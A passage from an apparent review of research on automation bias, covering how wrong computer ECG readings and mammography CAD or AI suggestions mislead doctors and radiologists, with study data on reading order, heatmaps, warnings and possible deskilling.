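The average gain is zero when the software is right 37.5% of the time. The residents would gain about 6 points if it were right 61% of the time, as in the Polish sample, and almost 13 points if it were right 90% of the time. So even rather poor software raises their average accuracy. But the formula treats all errors as equally serious, and it assumes that residents are misled equally often whatever the software's reputation. Doctors who have learned that the software is usually right may check it less, and its wrong diagnoses would then lower their accuracy by more than nine points.

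Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, had found that computer reports influenced doctors in ordinary practice more strongly. They gave 40 primary care physicians ten written cases with ECGs, and half of the physicians also received computer reports. Those with reports spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG and agreed more often with the original clinical diagnosis, but they also agreed more often with the reports that were wrong. Lindow and colleagues report that on two ECGs with a false rhythm diagnosis, only 24% and 10% of the physicians corrected it.

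Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, tested whether expertise protects against this. They recruited 15 cardiology fellows and 15 fellows in other specialties at a hospital in Brno, all of whom regularly read ECGs in its emergency department. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round they saw no proposed diagnosis. In another they saw a single proposal, which the researchers had made wrong for half the ECGs. In the last round they saw four proposals, one of them correct.

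| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct single proposal | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with a wrong single proposal | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The cardiology fellows were better readers overall, but the two groups were equally accurate when shown a correct computer proposal. The difference in how often they agreed with wrong proposals could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The proposals also didn't cause all of this agreement, since a fellow reading alone would sometimes have made the same mistake.

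The odds ratios deal with that problem because they include the round without proposals. The odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no proposal as with a wrong one, and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. Compared with reading alone, a correct proposal therefore multiplied the odds by 7.8 (10.87 / 1.40), and a wrong one multiplied them by 0.71 (1 / 1.40). Correct proposals again helped much more than wrong ones hurt. But half of the single proposals in this experiment were wrong, a higher error rate than most ECG software has, and the fellows may have become suspicious of them.

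Showing four proposed diagnoses gave the second-best results, after showing a single correct one. Novotny and colleagues suggest that a choice of diagnoses stops readers from fixing on one answer, and recommend that manufacturers consider offering several. The evidence for this is thin. The list always contained the right diagnosis, so a fellow who guessed would be right a quarter of the time, but a list from real software might not contain it. The round with four proposals also always came last, after the fellows had already read the tracings twice.

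A doctor can read the ECG correctly and still act on the computer's mistake. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case description and one ECG. Some copies included a false computer diagnosis of acute ischaemia, and the others had no computer reading. The residents' own interpretations hardly differed between the groups. But 30% of those given the false diagnosis recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those without it. The gap remained among residents who had read the ECG as ischaemia. Of these, 54% recommended the procedure if the computer's reading agreed, and 25% if there was none. They seem to have treated the computer's reading as a second opinion. The study used only one ECG, so the result may not hold for others, but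 it suggests that studies of reading accuracy alone underestimate how much a wrong computer diagnosis can affect patients.

Software can also mislead a doctor by printing "normal". Hassen and colleagues gave 191 doctors an ECG that the computer had read as normal, although one wave was upside down in a single trace, which can be a sign of a narrowed coronary artery. Of these doctors, 143 (75%) did not mention it. The study cannot show whether the computer's reading caused this, because every doctor saw the word "normal" on the ECG. They may have left out the upside-down wave because the sign is subtle, many doctors have never learned it, and it also occurs in healthy people.

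### Mistakes that doctors leave uncorrected

Doctors in experiments know they are being tested, but Lindow and colleagues looked at how doctors in ordinary Swedish practice handled the computer's 89 false diagnoses. The records contained the doctor's own reading in 77 cases. The doctor had accepted the computer's diagnosis in 36 of these (47%) and corrected it in 41. In nine cases, the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

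Because of these mistakes, doctors started 12 patients on anticoagulants, sent ten to an emergency department and referred one for an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm. Five of the 12 later received the right diagnosis. None of the 12 had a major bleed, but Lindow and colleagues put the usual rate at 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, so a group this small would be expected to have only about one every two or three years.

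Hospital doctors seem to do better. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, examined 2,298 ECGs with a computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients. Lindow and colleagues compare their own results with these and with a later hospital study by Hwan Bae's team:

| | Setting | Computer diagnoses that were wrong | Wrong diagnoses that doctors corrected |
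|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 76% |
| Hwan Bae's team | Hospital | 9% | 85% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 53% |

In the 2004 study, the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the computer's error in 24% of 382 cases, or about 92. The misdiagnosis changed the patient's care in 42%, presumably of those 92 cases, which would be about 39 patients.

The Swedish family doctors might have made many of the same mistakes without a computer, because a normal rhythm with frequent extra beats can look very like atrial fibrillation. In Tsai's trial, the residents read only 57% of the computer's problem cases correctly without a computer diagnosis, which is close to the 53% that the Swedish doctors corrected. The comparison is rough because the doctors and the tracings were different. But much of the failure to correct the software may come from a limited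 ability to read ECGs, whatever the cause, rather than from doctors no longer thinking for themselves.

### The claim that doctors have lost skill

Some cardiologists have long thought that computer readings make doctors worse at reading ECGs. Sathavorn, Treasure and Hurst (1996), in *Computer errors in electrocardiography*, wrote that computer reading had probably "diminished the ability of physicians to interpret electrocardiograms". They didn't claim to have measured this effect, and their paper was mainly about a type of computer error.

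Doctors' unaided reading is certainly poor. A 2020 review combined 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, and NEJM Journal Watch gives the average accuracy by level of training:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medical students | 42% |
| Residents | 56% |
| Practising physicians | 69% |
| Cardiologists and cardiology fellows | 75% |

These numbers are not evidence of a decline in skill, though they are often quoted as a warning about reliance on computers. Nobody seems to have given doctors a comparable test before ECG machines started printing diagnoses, so the 75% for cardiologists could be a fall, a rise, or no real change. Even an old test result would be hard to compare with this one. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of research going back to 1966, found substantial disagreement among cardiologists. If experts disagree about the right answer,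 a difference of a few points between two tests could easily come from the choice of tracings or judges.

The students' 42% is even weaker evidence, because students cannot lose an ability they have not yet acquired. A simpler explanation for their scores is that they have had too little practice to read ECGs well, whether or not computers exist. In *EYE-ECG*, Scherff, Kääb and colleagues (2024) tested 91 medical students in Munich who had all passed their cardiology course. These students had read an average of about 25 ECGs on their own, and 29% said they had never had any dedicated ECG training.

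Teaching after medical school may not fill the gap. According to *Are family practice residents able to interpret electrocardiograms?* (2003), residents scored no better at the end of an academic year than at the beginning, and often misread heart attacks and atrial fibrillation. Computer readings could be part of the reason, if residents relied on the printed diagnosis and missed the practice of reading ECGs themselves. But a lack of ECG teaching that year would also explain the result.

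Comparing doctors of different ages does not settle the question either. In *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms*, doctors judged whether tracings showed a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. They recognised 65% of the true cases and correctly rejected 79% of the others. The odds of a correct reading rose by 6% for every five years since medical school, or by about 42% over 30 years (1.06⁶ = 1.42). A single test cannot separate the effect of a doctor's experience from the effect of when that doctor trained, so this result can be interpreted in two ways. Computers may not have eroded skill, since the doctors who had worked with them longest read best. Or the oldest doctors may have learned to read before they came to rely on computers, while their younger colleagues never learned as well.

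The experiments include unaided readings by doctors who had worked with computer diagnoses for years, but none repeated the measurement later. Repeating the Brno experiment's unaided round today, with the same 100 tracings and fellows at the same stage of training, would show whether unaided reading there was getting worse. The cause would remain uncertain, because doctors who have never used computer readings are now hard to find.

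Computer readings could plausibly weaken doctors' skill by giving them less practice at diagnosis. Natali (2025), in a review of AI and deskilling in medicine, describes doctors' work changing from making diagnoses to approving those a machine proposes. Whether this has happened with ECGs depends on what doctors do when they see a printed diagnosis, since a doctor who really ignores it gets as much practice as before. The clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* mostly said they did not trust the software. Several had learned to ignore it, one of them as early as medical school.

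The Swedish records suggest that many doctors do not ignore the computer's reading, or at least that ignoring it does not protect them from the same mistakes. People who say they disregard the computer may also be influenced by it without realizing. In the Brno experiment, the single proposal affected how sure fellows felt even when they reached the right diagnosis. They were slightly more confident in their correct readings when the proposal was also correct than when it was wrong (8.40 against 7.76 out of 10 for the cardiology fellows).

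### How much practice is enough

Requiring a minimum amount of practice is one remedy if the danger is a lack of it. Hassen and colleagues reported in 2015 that the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association had set a standard of 500 supervised ECG readings during initial training and 100 a year afterwards. Experts chose these numbers by consensus. The 2003 review of competency found no evidence for any particular minimum, either for learning to read ECGs or for staying competent.

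A hundred ECGs a year is about two a week. It is unclear how much skill this preserves if every ECG comes with a computer diagnosis, because a doctor could meet the requirement largely by agreeing with the printout. Doctors would get even less practice at catching the software's mistakes. In the Swedish data, the software falsely diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter in 89 of 13,011 patients. At that rate, a doctor who reads 100 ECGs a year would see one such error about every 18 months, and a doctor who accepted it would often not find out that it was wrong.

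A more useful requirement might be for doctors to write down their own reading of some ECGs before they see the computer's. That would give them practice at the whole task and produce a record of their unaided accuracy, which hospitals now mostly lack. It would also lose some of the 25 to 28% of reading time that the computer saves, so hospitals would probably want to do it only for a sample.

### Deep-learning ECG programs

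Newer software may leave fewer mistakes for doctors to catch. *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (2019) compares Cardiologs, a deep-learning program, with an older program called Veritas. Physicians in the study checked the Veritas readings as usual. The researchers took 500 of the ECGs that either program had labelled as atrial fibrillation and asked experts for the correct diagnosis.

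| | Accuracy on the 500 ECGs | Accuracy where Veritas was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas alone | 80.2% | 0% |
| Veritas checked by a physician | 90.0% | 62% |
| Cardiologs alone | 91.2% | 90% |

Veritas was wrong on 99 of these ECGs, and the physicians corrected about 61 of them. They must also have changed about 12 correct readings into wrong ones, because they finished with 450 correct, and leaving all 401 of Veritas's correct readings alone would have given them about 462, or 92.4%. The physicians' checking clearly improved the older program's readings, but the deep-learning program did about as well without a physician.

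In a separate random sample of 1,473 ECGs, Cardiologs wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 0.5% of patients without the condition, compared with 1.3% for Veritas. The two programs found similar shares of the 39 true cases, 92% and 87% respectively.

More accurate software is an improvement for patients, and may remain one even if doctors become worse at reading ECGs themselves. Doctors disagree with it less often and have stronger grounds for accepting its readings. The clinicians who distrust today's programs do so partly because of frequent mistakes, and one called the readings "wildly inaccurate". If the program were rarely wrong, they would have less reason to check each tracing themselves. They would also have fewer chances to notice if their own skill had declined, unless someone tested them with the program switched off.

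## Experiments that give mammogram readers wrong advice

Tsai's ECG trial could measure the harm from wrong computer diagnoses because half of the residents read the same tracings without them. Researchers have also tried to measure this harm in mammogram reading, where a computer aid can mislead a reader in two ways. The reader can accept a false mark and recall a healthy woman, which psychologists call an error of commission, or pass over a cancer because the software did not mark it, which they call an error of omission.

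Readers in ordinary screening get far more practice with false marks than with cancers that CAD fails to mark. Early CAD left perhaps one or two cancers unmarked for every 1,000 women, and readers often did not find out about them for years.

A missing mark could do harm at two stages of reading. Gilbert and colleagues point out that readers miss some cancers because they never notice the abnormality, and others because they notice it and dismiss it. A reader who trusts the software may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or may notice something suspicious and then dismiss it, as the Tuscan radiologists often did.

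### Cancers that early CAD left unmarked

An English trial with 50 readers had found that CAD made no significant difference to their average accuracy, but it included only about 16 cases in which the software missed a cancer. To study how such misses affected readers, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked only the wrong places in 11 of the cancers and had put no marks on another nine.

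Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with CAD. The researchers did not tell them that the software would miss far more cancers than before. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, so few that the researchers suspected the cases might be very difficult. To check, they asked 19 other readers to read the same films without CAD, and this group recalled 68%.

| Share recalled | With CAD | Without CAD |
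|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with false marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy women with no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

Six of the cancers were probably undetectable. The researchers judged this from the answers of six senior readers, who looked at the films again knowing where each cancer was. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

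The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers were correctly marked, so the gap for unmarked cancers is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. In four of the five rows, the odds of recall with CAD were about half the odds without it (ratios of 0.47 to 0.58). For the unmarked cancers, they were about a third (0.31). The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign readers at random because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Only the additional drop for unmarked cancers suggests that the missing marks had an effect, and that drop is based on nine cancers.

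The table shows no sign that false marks led readers into the opposite error. Readers with CAD recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks than readers who never saw those marks.

To avoid comparing different readers, Stephen Taplin's team had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the results for cancers diagnosed within a year. Of the cancers the software marked, the radiologists found 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. Of the visible cancers it left unmarked, they found 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it, and Taplin commented that the technology is hard to ignore.

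A loss of seven points is more believable than the 25 points in the table above. Taplin's results also help explain why Gilbert's readers recalled so many more of the correctly marked cancers than of the others. In Taplin's study, the gap between marked and unmarked cancers was 53 points with CAD and 45 points when the same radiologists read without it. So about 85% of the gap existed because radiologists and software had trouble with the same cancers, and the marks caused the rest.

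In both of those studies the software made its own mistakes, but Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, deliberately varied the quality of the marks. Seven radiologists read 120 cases five times, once without marks and four times with marks that covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and included either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did better with marks than without them when the marks covered 90% of the abnormalities and only 0.5 per image were false. Their performance fell as the marks got worse, and with poorer marks they also missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas.

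A screening examination has four images, so 0.5 false marks per image is two per examination, about the same as the early CAD systems in clinics, and two per image is eight. Zheng's result therefore suggests that marks about as good as those from the systems then on sale could help radiologists, at least on a test set where 85 of the 120 cases contained an abnormality.

### Why a missing mark reassures

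It can be reasonable to take reassurance from an absence of marks. Early CAD marked most healthy women's mammograms somewhere, so an examination without any marks was a little unusual and more likely to be normal. Each of the 60-case sets in the original English trial had one or two cancers without marks and 6 to 11 healthy women without marks. Readers who had learned from those sets that an unmarked case was usually normal then read a set in which a third of the unmarked cases were cancers.

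Alberdi and colleagues found signs of the same habit when they reanalysed the trial. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when working alone tended to be closer to "no recall" with CAD. Its designers meant CAD to draw attention to cancers, but readers seem to have also used it to settle doubts about normal films.

Readers may also fail to notice when the software gets worse. Ten of the 20 readers with CAD filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the usual share of cancers, although it had missed two thirds instead of about one third. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

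The effect may be strongest when readers are unsure. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which CAD raised sensitivity for cancers that were fairly easy to detect and lowered it for difficult ones, apparently because readers relied on CAD more when they were unsure.

### A simulated AI that suggests the wrong category

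Newer software can suggest a conclusion as well as a place to look. In the American reporting system, BI-RADS, radiologists put each mammogram into a numbered category. Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing suspicious, 3 that a finding is probably benign, 4 that it is suspicious and 5 that it is very likely to be cancer. If the software suggests a category that is too high, it can encourage an unnecessary recall or biopsy, and if the category is too low, it can encourage the reader to dismiss a cancer.

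In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
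|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, an inexperienced radiologist gave the correct category for two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, and a very experienced one for five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. Radiologists at all three experience levels rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying the advice.

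Every radiologist had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have done alone. The difference between 80% and 20% presumably combines a gain from correct advice with a loss from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have categorised 60% of the mammograms correctly without advice, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 percentage points. If they would have got only 40% right, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and the correct ones raised it by 40.

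The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. In Tsai's ECG trial, residents scored 20 points lower when the computer gave a wrong diagnosis than when it gave a right one, but only nine points lower than when they read alone. The mammograms shown with wrong advice were also different from those shown with right advice, and may have been harder or easier to categorise.

The better results of the very experienced radiologists do not prove that they resisted the wrong advice, because they may have been more accurate to begin with. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, but correct suggestions could have hidden differences in their unaided accuracy.

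### The Milan study

A team led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan did include unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They first read them without AI, then with its suggested category, and finally with the suggestion and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the software. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category.

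For half of these altered cases, radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding. They followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). For the other half, they recorded an opinion before the suggestion appeared. In 61 of these 180 readings (33.9%), they first chose the right category, then changed it to match the wrong advice.

The 33.9% is the more convincing of the two figures. A radiologist who sees the advice first and chooses the wrong category might have chosen it anyway, especially when it is only one step away from the correct one, but a radiologist who records the right answer and then abandons it has almost certainly done so because of the advice. The true rate may be higher, because the 180 readings include those in which the first opinion was already wrong, leaving no correct answer to abandon.

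The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 25 of the 60 readings (41.7%) where they saw it first, and the most experienced in 18 of 60 (30%). Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the difference. Still, the pattern agrees with what Dratsch and colleagues found in a larger group.

Neither study tested the error of omission directly, since the AI always suggested a category. But this error still seems to occur with newer software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity for these cancers was 39% with AI and 71% without it.

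### Other people's opinions mislead too

Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, found that radiologists can overlook breast cancer when they have earlier diagnostic information about the case. These findings fit the Scottish records, in which second readers agreed with the first reader more often when the first reader was experienced.

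So the fair comparison for an AI reader is often another human reader, who also makes mistakes and influences colleagues. But a screening programme may use the same software for every mammogram, so a kind of cancer that the software tends to miss would go unmarked for all the programme's readers.

### Heatmaps and warnings

In Milan, the radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they also had heatmaps. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the advice first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second. The benefit was somewhat smaller in the researchers' adjusted analysis, where the odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce a rate of 36% to about 24%.

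Heatmaps may not help this much in practice. The session with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had already seen every case twice and the suggestions once. The researchers had also changed only the suggested category, not the software's analysis of the image. If the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it could contradict the altered advice and reveal the error. When real software makes a mistake, its heatmap may highlight the wrong area just as strongly.

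Rezazade Mehrizi, Dratsch and colleagues found little benefit from explaining the computer's suggestions. They had 92 radiologists each categorise both breasts in 15 cases. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists had only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others could open a heatmap and a list of features such as the shape and density of the mass. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, with or without an explanation. The researchers had many more participants than the Milan experiment and assigned them to groups at random, but each of the seven groups had only about 13 radiologists, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

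The same experiment tested whether a warning would help. Before they started, some radiologists watched a video in which experts described the pitfalls of medical AI. Others watched a video about its strengths, a video about both, or no video. The videos made little difference.

Stronger warnings may work better, though the evidence comes from people without medical training. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments with 40 people each, recruited through the University of Warwick. The researchers copied masses onto healthy mammograms and taught participants to recognise a few examples. Among the images with a mass, a red box standing in for CAD surrounded the mass in 60%, was in the wrong place in 20%, and was absent in the other 20%.

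In the first experiment, half the participants read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other half read that it could make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. Both groups made about the same number of mistakes. The messages in the second experiment were much blunter. One group read that CAD's boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The other read that the boxes were often wrong, that people relied on them instead of searching properly, and that they should ignore them. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. When the box was correct, both groups missed similarly few cancers.

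Half of the images in those two experiments contained a mass. In the third experiment, one in ten did, still far more than in screening. The strong warning again reduced false alarms from misplaced boxes but no longer reduced missed cancers. This is discouraging because missed cancers are the more serious error and are rare enough in practice to go unnoticed.

The benefit of the warning is also uncertain because the comparison group had clear instructions to use the boxes, which could explain some of the difference. The result for missed cancers in the second experiment was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Telling radiologists to ignore the software also makes little sense in a clinic that has paid for it. The participants did not manage to follow that instruction, since they still made more mistakes when the box was in the wrong place.

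More thorough education has not solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases with a language model, and those whose model made deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not fully protect the doctors from these errors. It may still have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

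Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making sure that they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to a press release from RSNA, the North American society of radiologists. Pesapane's team recommends that readers record an opinion before they see the AI's, but their own results suggest that this may not protect much against wrong advice. The radiologists in Milan followed wrong advice almost as often when they had already written down the right answer as when they had not.

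### From the test room to the clinic

The experiments probably overstate or understate the effect in ordinary screening, and it is hard to know which. In the three experiments with suggested categories, the advice was wrong in 27% to 30% of cases, far more often than researchers would expect from software in clinical use. Frequent mistakes give readers more chances to be misled, but also more reason to distrust the advice. In a clinic, a radiologist might see hundreds of correct results in a row and be less prepared for the next wrong one.

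These readings did not affect any patients. Radiologists who know this may be less careful than usual, or more careful because they know someone is checking their answers. In a clinic, they could also consult a colleague, and in Europe a second reader would normally look at the same mammogram.

Taplin's result allows a rough estimate of how much automation bias might have lowered readers' sensitivity with early CAD. In the English trial's test sets, the software missed about a third of the cancers. If readers lose 7.3 percentage points of sensitivity on that third and gain nothing on the rest, their overall sensitivity falls by about 2.4 points. Lehman's comparison of 107 American radiologists with and without CAD found a gap of 6.3 points. This much automation bias could explain a good part of that gap, but probably not all of it. That is another reason to suspect that differences between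 the clinics or chance contributed.

None of these experiments measured skill loss. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen only ten of the system's suggestions before the test cases, far too few to weaken an ability that takes years to build. In Milan, the radiologists who changed a right answer to a wrong one had just shown that they could read the mammogram correctly, and they might have read just as well the next day with the software off.

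## Whether readers search before or after they see the marks

The radiologists in Milan followed wrong advice almost as often when they recorded their own opinion first as when they saw the advice first. This casts some doubt on the rule, as old as mammography CAD, that radiologists should search the images before they see the marks. But with only 180 readings for each arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The order could also affect radiologists' skill even if it barely affects their immediate accuracy.

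### Reading first, then looking at the marks

The FDA approved early CAD for what radiologists call second-reader use, in which the software takes the place of a colleague who looks afterwards. The radiologist works in four steps:

1. Search all the images with the marks hidden.
2. Make a provisional decision about whether to recall the woman.
3. Display the marks and look again at each marked place.
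4. Make the final decision.

A mark can add a recall, but a missing mark should not remove one, as Nover and colleagues explain.

Searching before seeing the marks was supposed to ensure that radiologists fully searched every part of the breast themselves, including places where the software would miss a cancer. It also kept the two or more false marks per examination from distracting them before they finished.

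This only works if the first search is as careful as it would be without the software. Suppose the radiologist finds a share *a* of the cancers in the first search, the software marks a share *m* of the rest, and the radiologist accepts a share *r* of those correct marks. The share of cancers found in the end is:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m* × *r*

Nover and colleagues cite research in which radiologists missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. But Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that radiologists ignored more than two thirds of the software's prompts. If radiologists accept 30% of the correct prompts, CAD raises their sensitivity from 79% to about 84%. If they still accept 30% but search less carefully because they know the marks are coming, and find only 73% of the cancers before seeing them, their final sensitivity is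 79%, the same as without CAD.

The second look also takes time. If readers spent three seconds on each mark, 2.5 false marks per examination would add about two hours for every 1,000 women. Reading those examinations once takes about 16 hours, at the average of 59 seconds each given in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In chest CT, a scan made up of many X-ray slices, several studies found that radiologists read faster and performed only slightly worse when they saw the marks from the start, according to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*.

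It is hard to tell how closely radiologists kept to the required order. Fenton's first two registry studies could not show when a radiologist displayed the marks. In the Florence test, radiologists often broke the rule against dismissing findings the computer had not marked. Violations of the rule about searching first are even harder to notice, because a radiologist who glances at the images for a few seconds before displaying the marks has technically followed it.

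### Marks from the start

In concurrent use, the radiologist can see the marks at any time during the reading. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises manufacturers, suggests different tests for second-reader and concurrent software. For second-reader software, radiologists read each case without the marks and then look again with them, possibly in the same session. For concurrent software, they read with and without the marks in separate sessions at least four weeks apart.

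Radiologists who expect a second look may do worse in the first, a weakness the single-session test shares with Freer and Ulissey's study in Texas.

American rules for this kind of software require the labelling to describe the intended reading protocol and the training users need in order to follow it, according to the text in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. The rules do not prescribe one reading order for every product.

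*Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography* (2020) tests concurrent use of MammoScreen, a deep-learning system. Serena Pacilè of Therapixel, the company that makes it, led the study. Fourteen radiologists read 240 mammograms twice, once with the software and once without. Ridley, in *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography*, gives the results:

| | Without AI | With AI from the start |
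|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Specificity | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.769 | 0.797 |

The small rise in specificity could have been due to chance. Sensitivity improved modestly, without the extra false alarms that usually accompanied early CAD in tests. None of the radiologists in the study saw the marks only after searching, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better that way.

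Readers took longer over mammograms with high software scores, and about the same time or slightly less over those with very low scores. Since most women in screening do not have cancer, a programme might save a little time overall. The risk is that readers would also spend less time on a mammogram that shows cancer but has a low score.

Other studies suggest concurrent use does not reliably save time. In the study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists took 30.8 seconds per examination with AI and 29.4 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time was 25 seconds for examinations with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Some of that gap may be because images with many marks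 are more complicated to begin with.

### Comparing the arrangements directly

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared different ways of showing the marks, tested on students with no training in radiology. With each one, a student judged 1,000 single images, 100 of which contained a mass. Red boxes, standing in for CAD, correctly marked 60% of the masses, as in Kunar and Watson's experiments, and also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images.

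In the first experiment, students either saw the boxes from the start or could ask for them after giving an answer. In the second, they either saw the boxes from the start or always saw them after giving an answer, as in second-reader use.

| | Masses missed, boxes from the start | Masses missed, boxes after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (boxes only on request) | 26% | 32% |
| Second experiment (boxes always shown) | 29% | 21% |

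Students who could choose whether to see the boxes asked for them on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a mass. They raised fewer false alarms than when they saw the boxes from the start (17% against 30%), and this seems to be mostly because they saw fewer false boxes.

When students always searched each image before seeing the boxes, they missed fewer masses without raising more false alarms. The benefit came mainly from images with a box in the wrong place. But when the box was correct, they missed 11% of the masses, compared with 6% when they saw the box from the start. Kunar suggests that some students stuck to their first answer.

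The better arrangement may depend on how accurate the software is. Based on Kunar's figures, the two would work equally well if the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of the masses, depending on how the overall averages were weighted. With more accurate software, people might find more cancers by seeing the marks from the start. This conflicts with Kunar's recommendation that clinics always show the marks second, but it is a rough extrapolation from 20 students.

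The students' task was also very different from screening. They gave their first answer after an average of 1.25 seconds and their second half a second later, whereas a mammogram reader spends most of a minute on an examination. After adjusting for how readily they answered "present", their overall ability to tell masses from normal tissue did not differ between the two arrangements. Kunar finds this hard to reconcile with the drop in missed masses.

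Radiologists may soon have better evidence. According to a July 2025 RSNA press release, the researchers who reported the 30.8-second readings were comparing AI results shown when a reader opens a case with results shown on request.

### Marks on request, or only above a score

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) tested a system that hides its marks until the reader queries a suspicious location, then shows its score for that spot. At false-alarm rates below 10%, mean sensitivity rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it. Reading time hardly changed, from 84.7 seconds per case without the software to 85.9 with it.

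A later experiment compared this system with ordinary second-reader marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations with each. Their accuracy, measured as the partial area under a version of the ROC curve, rose from 0.57 to 0.62 when they could query a location, but the ordinary marks did not improve it. Many of the examinations contained a mass, so the results may differ in screening, where cancers are rare.

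This kind of software can keep a reader from wrongly dismissing a cancer they have noticed, but it can't help them find one they haven't noticed. Because the reader still has to do the whole search, it protects independent searching more strictly than second-reader use does.

The software could also show its opinion only when its score is high. *Prospective evaluation* describes a workflow in which the AI flagged 1,345 examinations, 12.4% of the total, for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. That is about 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer, compared with the thousands of false marks per extra cancer that early CAD produced. A higher threshold would have flagged only 896 examinations and still caught ten of the 11 cancers. Most reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading.

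This arrangement leaves most readings free of marks. But readers who know the software will check their work may still relax, and the figures do not show whether they did.

### The form and wording of the message

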